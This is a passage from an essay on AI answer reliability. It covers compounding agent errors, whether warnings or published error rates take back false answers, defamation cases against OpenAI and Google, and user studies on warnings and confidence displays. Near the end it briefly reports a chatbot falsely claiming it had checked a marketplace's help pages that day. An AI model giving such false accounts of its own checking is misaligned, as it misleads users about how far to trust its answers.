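A third case is an AI agent doing a long task in which each step builds on earlier ones. If the task has 100 steps, each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, and any error spoils the result, the agent succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, it needs each step to be about 99.95 per cent reliable, or 99.995 per cent if there are 1,000 steps. A familywise limit is appropriate here by Benjamini and Hochberg's own test, because one error makes the final result wrong.

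However, the family is the set of steps in one task, so a company whose agents complete a million separate tasks needs no more confidence in each step than one whose agents complete ten. An agent can also make up for unreliable steps by checking its work. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, steps that are 99 per cent reliable give it a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Finding and correcting errors

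A developer should put more effort into finding errors when there are more users, even if harms simply add up. In the earlier example, an answer has a credence of 0.99, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −9. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 10, so a check that always finds and corrects an error gains 0.1 per person on average. If the check takes effort worth 50, it isn't worth doing for one person. The total gain equals that effort at 500 people and reaches 100,000 at a million.

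The system needs 90 per cent confidence to give the answer, however many people ask. A developer can be right to let it answer the first person who asks, but wrong to leave the answer unchecked after a million have asked. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent instead of checking it would deprive everyone of an answer that is very probably true.

A large system also gives its developer more opportunities to discover a fault. If a fault affects one answer in 100,000, it probably won't appear in the first thousand answers, but it should appear about ten times in a million. Users may report some of these errors, and the developer can look for others with the same cause. A small developer might reasonably be unaware of the same fault, but a company with millions of users and the money to investigate their complaints has less excuse.

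A developer may not notice a problem quickly even when a system answers more questions. *Available Guardrails (2026)* studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, including one that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. When 30 per cent of the requests were outside the system's scope, the accuracy of its accepted answers fell to 75.3 per cent. Adjusting for the new mix of requests could restore accuracy to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of them.

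If the requests look the same as before, a change in which answers are correct is harder to detect. A developer can detect it only by having people check fresh answers, and in the study 2,000 checks detected a small change of this kind only 11.3 per cent of the time. By the time the developer notices, many people may have acted on false answers, and repairing the system does not help them. If the developer kept records of who received those answers, it can send them corrections. The number of people it needs to contact grows with the number who asked.

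## Does a warning or a published error rate take the answers back?

A developer can send corrections only after finding an error, and sending them is slow. A warning takes almost no effort and reaches every user in advance. If it also took the answers back, the system would no longer be asserting them, so the preface statement would have nothing to contradict and the paradox would disappear. Whether a warning can do this depends partly on its wording.

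### Four messages about error

Suppose a system has given 100 answers, one of which is that a museum opened in 1987. Its developer could add any of four messages.

| Message | Subject | Smallest group of answers it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| "These answers may include mistakes" | A possibility | None |
| "Some of these answers are wrong" | The whole set | All 100 |
| "9 per cent of these answers are wrong" | The whole set | Any 92 |
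| "I am 70 per cent sure that the museum opened in 1987" | One answer | None |

The first message, a blanket warning, could be true even if all 100 answers were right. The second, the preface statement, contradicts the 100 answers taken together but no smaller group, because the error could be among the answers left out. The third, an error-rate disclosure, also conflicts with smaller groups. If nine answers are wrong, only 91 are right, so nobody can consistently accept the disclosure and any 92 of the answers. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the disclosure would conflict with any 51 answers, but no rate below 100 per cent contradicts any one answer on its own.

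This assumes that the 9 per cent counts errors among these same 100 answers. Published rates usually come from tests on other questions, as Oumi's figure for Google did. Such a figure can make it very likely that some of the 100 answers are wrong, but it does not strictly contradict them.

Makinson pointed out that an analysis of words like "may" might solve MacIver's puzzle about the 10.15 train but would not solve the preface paradox. Perhaps "I could be wrong" means only that timetables are sometimes out of date, which is no reason to stop believing there is a 10.15 train. A developer can explain "may include mistakes" in the same way, but not "some of these answers are wrong".

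A blanket warning is therefore easy to reconcile with the answers, but it can understate what the developer knows. Suppose a baker puts nuts in every tenth loaf, mixes up the loaves and labels them all "may contain nuts". The label is accurate for each loaf, since nobody can tell which ones have nuts, but it is too weak as a description of the whole batch, because the baker knows that some loaves do.

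The fourth message does not contradict the answer either, since the museum could have opened in 1987 whether or not the system is sure of it. But replying "1987, but I am only 70 per cent sure" weakens the answer from a flat assertion to something closer to a guess. If the museum opened in 1986, the guess was wrong, but the system may still be well calibrated. Of the four messages, only this one can show which answers the system is more sure of, and it can't do that if the system attaches the same percentage to everything.

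### The dilemma

A developer who hopes that a blanket warning will take care of the false answers faces a dilemma.

1. The warning either cancels the answers or leaves them standing.
2. If it cancels them, the system has told its users nothing, so the service is useless.
3. If it leaves them standing, the system has asserted every answer, including the false ones.
4. So no blanket warning can keep the service useful and also free the developer from responsibility for its errors.

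A blanket warning cannot cancel only the false answers, though the developer might like it to, because it applies equally to every answer and nobody knows in advance which ones are false. If it cancels the nine wrong answers out of 100, it also cancels the 91 right ones.

Step 2 is too strong. An answer can be useful even if nobody vouches for it, as long as it is easier to check than to find. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find a museum's opening date and one minute to check a suggested date. If 91 per cent of the system's suggestions are right, a user who checks each one and starts again when it is wrong spends an average of 1 + 0.09 × 10, or 1.9 minutes, so the service is still worth using. But if checking a date takes the same ten minutes of research, the suggestion saves no time. And many people ask because they want an answer they can rely on without research.

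Step 3 is harder to reject, but it doesn't make the warning pointless. A disclosure can be evidence about the speaker without retracting anything. Suppose a witness testifies that a car was blue and adds that she wasn't wearing her glasses. She has helped the court judge how far to trust her testimony, but she hasn't withdrawn it, so if the car turns out to have been green, she was still wrong.

Error-rate disclosures seem to work the same way. Learning the rate can give users reason to trust each answer more, if they had expected a higher one, and a retraction could hardly have that effect. If an answer turns out to be false, someone who has only disclosed an error rate still has to correct it, which would be unnecessary if they had already retracted it.

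This reading becomes less plausible as the error rate rises. If a developer announced that 60 per cent of a system's answers were wrong, a user who knew nothing else should think the museum probably did not open in 1987. The disclosure would not retract the answer, but the user would have little reason to treat it as more than a guess. At the error rates of a careful author, or of a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, the answers still stand, and the developer is in the same position as Makinson's author.

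### Walters v. OpenAI

People have sued over what AI systems said about them, so courts have had to decide whether a warning takes back an answer. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied, falsely, that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

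ChatGPT had given Riehl several warnings. According to a court filing available from Law360, a notice below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use required users to verify the output and "take ultimate responsibility" for anything they published. These terms reverse the custom of prefaces, in which authors accept responsibility for any remaining errors.

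ChatGPT also gave warnings about this particular request. The court noted, in a passage that AEI quotes, that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he provided and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Riehl also had his own reasons for doubt, because he sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Within an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false.

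Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, so for this reader the warnings did take the answer back.

The court relied on the general notices, the specific warnings and Riehl's own knowledge together, so the ruling does not show that a blanket warning would be enough by itself. Someone who had never used ChatGPT and asked about a lawsuit within its training data would have had only the general notices. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if such disclaimers were sufficient.

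Walters had argued for the other side of the dilemma. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, his lawyers wrote that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that "research tools are not works of fiction". ChatGPT would be of little use for research if users could not take its output as factual.

The court also seems to conflate whether ChatGPT stated a fact with whether Riehl believed it. In a passage that Goldman quotes, the court held that a user like Riehl would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it". But people verify things that might be true, and Riehl would have had nothing to check if the output had made no claim about Walters. A speaker can make assertions that nobody believes, as notorious liars often do.

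The court's second ground bears more directly on the preface paradox. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. The court replied that no publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, even a careful developer would be liable for every error its language model made. This resembles the reply to the argument that a speaker who is certain to break the norm of assertion should stop speaking. Believing the preface statement is not a fault in itself, and speakers should be judged by how much care they take. Walters had produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages, so the case was a weak test of what warnings can do.

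### The Munich ruling

A German court rejected a similar defence in May 2026. In LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained about the AI Overview that appeared when people searched for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, and linked the publishers to other companies, but none of the pages it cited made that connection.

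The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, not merely a list of what other people had written. Google's system had evaluated the pages, arranged the results in its own way, drawn new conclusions and advised readers what to do. Since only Google could influence how the system worked, the court held Google responsible for the result.

Google replied that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that the ability of others to discover that a statement is false does not excuse whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is responsible for a statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct the reader's impression. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable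 and had to check every link. Google faced the dilemma because it wanted users to value the overviews as answers but not to treat them as something it had told them.

It is less clear what warning users saw. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, takes the court to have found that the overview carried no visible warning of unreliability. The judgment mentions a label identifying the text as an AI overview and a three-dot symbol that opened a box with further information, whose contents it does not reproduce. The court did find that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and therefore did not have to decide what a prominent warning would have achieved. A general reminder to check would probably not have changed the result, since the court was willing to assume that users already knew they should. A note that none of the cited pages connected the publishers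 with the other companies might have changed it, because readers would have known which claim to doubt.

Correcting one overview did not settle the matter either. By the time of the judgment, the overview instead warned readers not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious company of the same sort. But the system keeps generating new overviews, so the old claims could return, and Google had not made a binding promise to prevent this. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

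The order is an interim injunction and awarded no damages. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said that "the overwhelming majority" of its overviews provide accurate information. This is close to Leitgeb's proposal that the author of a long book asserts only that most of its sentences are true. Google's statement may well be correct, but it does not address the publishers' complaint, which was about two particular overviews.

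### Whose statement is it?

Google might avoid the dilemma if its overviews only reported what other people had written. Someone who says "According to the town's website, the museum opened in 1987" has not asserted that it did. Four days after the Munich ruling, a court in Berlin took a similar view in a trade mark case, LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was summarising other people's websites and providing the technical means to display their content, rather than using the brand names in its own commercial communication.

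Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds "markedly different views" of the search engine's role. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings can be reconciled, because the Berlin answers largely kept to the linked pages while the Munich overview went beyond them. The legal questions also differed. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using a trade mark, and Google could make a statement of its own without doing so.

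Treating the overviews as reports of what the linked pages claimed would not have helped Google in Munich. The overview would still have been false, because none of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies. This reading would also make some true answers false. The overview's claim about Coachella tickets on AXS may well have been true, but it was wrong as a report of the cited pages.

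Two other German courts have held companies responsible for their chatbots' false statements. In a September 2025 order, the Hamburg Regional Court held xAI responsible for a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact, partly because Grok describes its statements as based on facts, which leads users to give them special weight (LG Hamburg, 2025). Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed a chatbot's false statements to Aesthetify, the beauty-treatment company that used it on its website, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

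Vetrugno sees these rulings and an earlier one from Frankfurt as a sign that German courts are converging. That conclusion may be premature, because it leaves out the Berlin ruling and the higher courts have not yet decided.

### Notice of particular falsehoods

The American activist and filmmaker Robert Starbuck has sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. One was that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win, so it has not decided whether Google defamed him.

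Google argued that its warnings would have prevented any reasonable person from relying on the statements. The court left this for later, because it did not know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. It also noted that a statement can be defamatory under Delaware law even if nobody believed it. This makes *Walters* less helpful to Google, because one of the points in OpenAI's favour was that Riehl did not believe what he read.

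Because both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the standard does not require ill will. A liar meets it, but someone who believes only the preface statement does not seem to. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl's answer "would probably be false". With an error rate of 9 per cent and no further information, any given answer is probably true.

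Starbuck alleges that Google knew more than this. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about false statements by an earlier Google chatbot, and he wrote to the company in July and August 2025. Google's legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared. The Delaware Superior Court did not know exactly what was in the letters, but it reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted but did nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice.

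The court thus distinguished being notified of particular falsehoods from knowing that a system sometimes errs. This matches the distinction between a liar and an author with a modest preface. But AI systems complicate it, because they can generate new false statements after someone complains about an earlier one. Suppose Starbuck's letters described a false claim about a riot, and the system later invented a criminal conviction. Nobody at Google would have been notified of the claim about the conviction.

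A developer who didn't know that a particular claim was false might still have had good reason to expect it to be. Suppose a system's overall error rate is 1 per cent, but a developer who investigates a complaint finds that 18 of its 20 claims about one person's criminal record are invented. The next such claim is probably false too, whatever its wording. The developer doesn't know that a particular sentence is false, but knows something much more specific than the preface statement. It would be odd to let the developer ignore this because the system invents a different crime each time. The Delaware court was at least willing to consider the complaints about the earlier chatbot as evidence, partly because Google had merged that chatbot into its current product.

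Starbuck also relies on statements that Google's AI generated about itself. According to his complaint, these statements said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of routinely misrepresenting the truth about him. The court replied that it could reject the statements at this stage only by inferring that the AI's output was never true.

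The court was right that a source that says many false things can also say something true, but this is a weak reason to believe the admissions. A chatbot with no record of its other conversations could easily have invented the number of users. The court decided only that the admissions might be accurate and that the parties should investigate them.

### Where the law and the norms of assertion differ

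The Munich court's approach seems to match the truth norm only in part. Google did not have to be at fault, so the court could have forbidden it to repeat a damaging falsehood even if the overview had rested on excellent evidence. But the court also put the burden of proof on Google for several of the damaging claims, and treated them as untrue because Google had not provided enough evidence for them. A true claim could therefore be unlawful to repeat, whereas under the truth norm a true assertion breaks no rule, however little the speaker can prove.

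Negligence is closer to the norm of reasonable belief, but it concerns the care a publisher takes rather than the support for each statement. OpenAI could take every reasonable precaution, and so not be negligent, while its system still produced an answer that failed the norm because it had no support. Conversely, a careless developer whose system happens to say something true about a person has not defamed anyone, even if the answer had no support.

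American law also treats the same false sentence differently depending on whom it describes. A public figure has to prove actual malice, while a private person may have to prove only negligence under Tennessee law, which Google wants the court to apply to Starbuck's case. No norm of assertion makes this distinction, so a speaker needs as much evidence to say that a celebrity committed a crime as to say it of a neighbour.

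Starbuck must show that the people at Google who were responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. It is not enough that the company had the information somewhere. But usually nobody at a company reads an AI system's answer before the user does, so a developer could avoid knowing that any particular answer is false by never checking. By ordinary standards of good inquiry, not checking would make the developer's position worse. The law gives the developer some reason to check, because courts can count ignoring a known or suspected error as evidence of actual malice, but only once someone has raised the suspicion.

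These differences affect what a developer risks by publishing error rates. On the Georgia court's reasoning, an overall rate of 9 per cent should do little harm in court, since it shows only that the developer knows its system can make mistakes. A rate for a narrower kind of answer could be more damaging. If a developer reported that 60 per cent of its system's claims about private individuals' criminal records were false, and let the system go on making them, the developer could hardly deny knowing that the next one would probably be false. But that rate would also be the most useful one to someone reading such a claim.

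## Do warnings and error rates help readers judge a single answer?

Someone who knows only that 9 per cent of a system's answers are wrong can be 91 per cent confident in any one of them. That is enough for some decisions. A person choosing between two systems can compare their error rates and pick the more accurate one, and a person who needs to be 95 per cent sure knows to check everything this system tells them. But the error rate is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong.

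Suppose a reader has 100 answers from a system that is right 91 per cent of the time, and has time to check 20 of them. Checking always reveals whether an answer is true. A reader who trusts every answer accepts about nine false ones. A reader who doubts every answer equally can discard them all, which loses about 91 true answers. Alternatively, that reader can check 20 at random, which should catch about two of the nine errors.

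A reader who is given a well-calibrated confidence level for each answer can judge a single answer much better. If the system gives 80 answers at 99 per cent confidence and 20 at 59 per cent, the expected number of errors is 0.8 in the first group and 8.2 in the second, again nine in total.

| Reader | Errors caught | False answers accepted | True answers wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0 | 9 | 0 |
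| Doubts everything and uses nothing | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| Doubts everything equally and checks 20 at random | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Checks the 20 least certain answers | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Confidence figures help a reader choose which answers to check only if they tend to be higher for true answers than for false ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A reader who is 91 per cent confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no reason to check one before another. An overall error rate has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones, while the confidence figures in this example score about 0.89.

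### Experiments with blanket warnings

A blanket warning gives even less information than an error rate, but it could still help if it prompted people to think harder. A useful warning would make them less likely to follow wrong answers but no less likely to follow right ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a warning helps with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, about half of it bad, and could change their answers. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, when the advice differed from a participant's first answer, the reminder reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56 to 44 per cent. They followed right advice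 slightly more often, 71 per cent of the time compared with 66 per cent without the reminder. On the jar estimates, the reminder did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

The improvement on the logic questions is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and it was one of nine comparisons with the control group on those questions. It would not be significant at 5 per cent after the Bonferroni correction or Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. Each participant also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

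A trial with medical students found that warning them about ChatGPT's mistakes had no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After the students chose one, they read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw a prominent warning changed 15.9 per cent of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3 per cent for those who did not. Both groups gave the advice little weight, so the warning had little trust to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether the warning helped anyone spot an error.

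Blanket warnings may do little because most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for Google and the Ad Council and found high awareness of AI mistakes. Many respondents also said they checked AI output, though people may overstate how often they do.

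In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a longer warning, a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information, and showed others only a standard disclaimer. The cards lowered trust by just under half a standard deviation, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model, although confidence rose among participants who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked effortful thinking. The study measured attitudes, so it does not show whether anyone got better at recognising a bad answer.

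Even people with extensive training can be misled by AI errors. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of this kind and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, telling people that AI was an unreliable source lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), these descriptions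 helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

### What people do with an accuracy figure

The best-known experiments on stated accuracy predate chatbots. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some participants were told that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate, and others were told nothing about its accuracy.

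People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90 or 95 per cent, but the effect was modest. Stated accuracy explained 3.6 per cent of the variation in how often participants' final predictions agreed with the model's, and 6.1 per cent of the variation in how often they switched to its prediction after disagreeing. After participants learned halfway through that the model had been right 80 per cent of the time so far, these figures fell to 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. A bonus for correct predictions made no significant difference.

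In a second experiment, with 757 people, some learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55 per cent of the time. After that, whether its stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent no longer made a significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, found a lasting difference between stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent. Participants seem to have treated the stated accuracy roughly as they should, as a starting point to revise with experience. But they never learned which predictions had been right, so neither the stated nor the observed accuracy could help them choose between predictions.

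Users of a search engine or chatbot rarely get such a clear report of its past accuracy. They discover some errors by accident and miss others, so a published figure may influence them for longer than it did the participants in these experiments.

People can also misread accuracy figures. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested people's ability to detect deception and found that any statement about a model's accuracy increased their trust in it, even a statement that it was right only 50 per cent of the time. With two possible verdicts, that is no better than chance. Perhaps seeing any figure makes people think a system has been well tested. Explaining the figure as a frequency, as in "right in 5 cases out of 10", removed almost all of this effect.

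Understanding an AI system's stated accuracy does not guarantee better decisions. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to grasp but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system or how well people and system performed together. We should expect this if the difficulty lies in the figure itself, since someone who understands that nine answers in 100 are wrong still doesn't know whether a particular answer is one of them.

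### The gap between models and readers

Models often have some information about which of their answers are doubtful, but readers may not receive it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, with the estimates of 301 people. Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

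The models' own confidence had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than chance (0.5). Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers had also prompted the models to write some explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, and no participant saw a system whose wording always matched its confidence, but the result suggests that readers can use information about single answers when they get it.

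The participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when they recognised a doubtful one. In the example with 100 answers, the careful reader succeeds partly because checking always reveals the truth. Confidence figures are less useful to someone who cannot check.

Newer experiments also show mixed benefits. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which people solved visual puzzles with an AI model's suggested solutions. When people saw a probability beside each suggestion, they recovered from 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 16.2 per cent when they saw a written explanation. But they accepted fewer of the right ones, 75.8 per cent compared with 84.2 per cent. There was no statistical evidence that either the probabilities or the explanations improved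 overall accuracy beyond what the suggestions alone achieved.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. If people behaved the same way with the 100 answers, seeing the probabilities would lead them to accept about two fewer of the nine wrong answers, but also about eight fewer of the 91 right ones. They would probably behave differently with a more accurate system, but the calculation shows why a small increase in suspicion can do more harm than good when most answers are true.

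Readers also disagree about what "confidence" means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about a chatbot that displayed its confidence as a percentage. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and one as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. Another assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A reader who makes this last mistake will skip the checking that the figure was meant to guide.

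The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various signs of confidence, with sources, or with neither. The signs of confidence slightly affected how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This is less damning than it sounds, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of how likely it was to be right.

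Help with checking an answer may be more useful to readers than an error rate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who received the most relevant passages worked faster than those who received the whole document, and were about as accurate. Those who received another AI explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

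### Duties to disclose accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

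The duty will not help most of the readers discussed so far. A chatbot that answers questions about museums is not a high-risk system. Where the duty does apply, the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so an employer would see the accuracy of a screening tool but a rejected applicant might not.

A published error rate can also be wrong, or impossible for outsiders to assess. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital can't tell from either label which errors count. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably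 inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

Such a low rate is hard to establish. If the rate is per summary, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, the 5.4 million summaries Pieces had produced could contain up to about 54 severe errors.

The two sides settled in 2024. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* reports that the agreement requires Pieces to disclose in its marketing the known risks of error, what its figures mean, and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an independent auditor substantiate its claims about the figures. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination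 rate accurately. The settlement did not determine the true rate, so a hospital that wanted to know it still had to look at how Pieces calculated its figure.

### What makes an error rate informative

Suppose a developer randomly selects 5,000 questions that users asked in November 2026. It has people check the answers that version 4 of its system gave, and counts an answer as wrong if any claim in it is false.

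| Topic | Questions | Declined | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and places | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 57 | 2% |
| Prices and opening hours | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Medicines | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| All | 5,000 | 850 | 4,150 | 217 | 5.2% |

If the developer advertised only the overall error rate of 5.2 per cent, someone asking about a shop's opening hours would not learn that their risk of a false answer is nearly three times as high. The breakdown shows this, and it also shows which answers are most worth checking. Someone who checked only the answers about prices and opening hours would check 19 per cent of all the answers and find 55 per cent of the false ones, whereas checking the same number at random would find only 19 per cent.

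A finer breakdown would base each row on fewer questions, which is the reference class problem again. Even with 500 answers about medicines, the true error rate could plausibly be from 6 to 11 per cent, so the developer should publish the number of answers as well as the percentage.

The share of questions declined matters because a system can lower its error rate by answering less. This one was right in 94.8 per cent of its answers but gave a right answer to only 78.7 per cent of the questions, and half of the people who asked about medicines got no answer. The 94.8 per cent figure is more useful to someone who already has an answer, and the 78.7 per cent figure to someone deciding whether to consult the system.

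The definition of an error can change the result just as much. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, the share of responses with a major error was about seven times the share of incorrect claims. A developer who counted only the main point of each answer would miss false details around it. A misspelt name and a wrong dose are both errors, so severity needs a definition too, as the dispute over Pieces showed.

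The source of the test questions determines which readers an error rate applies to. A test made of questions that earlier models got wrong will probably overstate the errors in ordinary use, while a test of easy questions will understate them. The date and version matter because systems can change within months, as Google's summaries did between Oumi's two tests. An old error rate may make readers too suspicious if the system has since improved, or too trusting if an update has made it worse on their kind of question.

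### Would anyone read it?

One objection is that hardly anyone who wants to know when a shop closes will study a table first. Bo and colleagues lend this some support, citing evidence that people ignore explanations that take more effort than the task. In the experiment with risk cards, participants had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, so the effect would probably be smaller for people who could skip the cards. Developers often neglect such disclosures too. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4 per cent of the model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

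None of these findings shows how many users would open a table of error rates, or how many would change their behaviour afterwards. The objection also matters less if other people read the table. Hospitals choosing software, regulators and journalists have more reason to study error rates than a person with one question, and their scrutiny can benefit users who never see the figures.

The developer can also show users only the row they need. The system could display this note beside an answer about opening hours: "About 15 in 100 of our answers on this topic are wrong. Check the shop's website." The note would give a frequency, which people seem to interpret better than a bare percentage, and show where the system tends to fail, as the descriptions in Cabrera's experiments did. None of the studies above tested this exact combination.

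The advice about where to check is important. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a person who asked a chatbot about an online marketplace's seller fees and then saw a warning that the details might be out of date. The warning immediately prompted the person to ask whether the fees were current, but they asked the same chatbot. It replied that it had checked the marketplace's help pages that day, although it had no way to do so. The person realised this only after a second warning.
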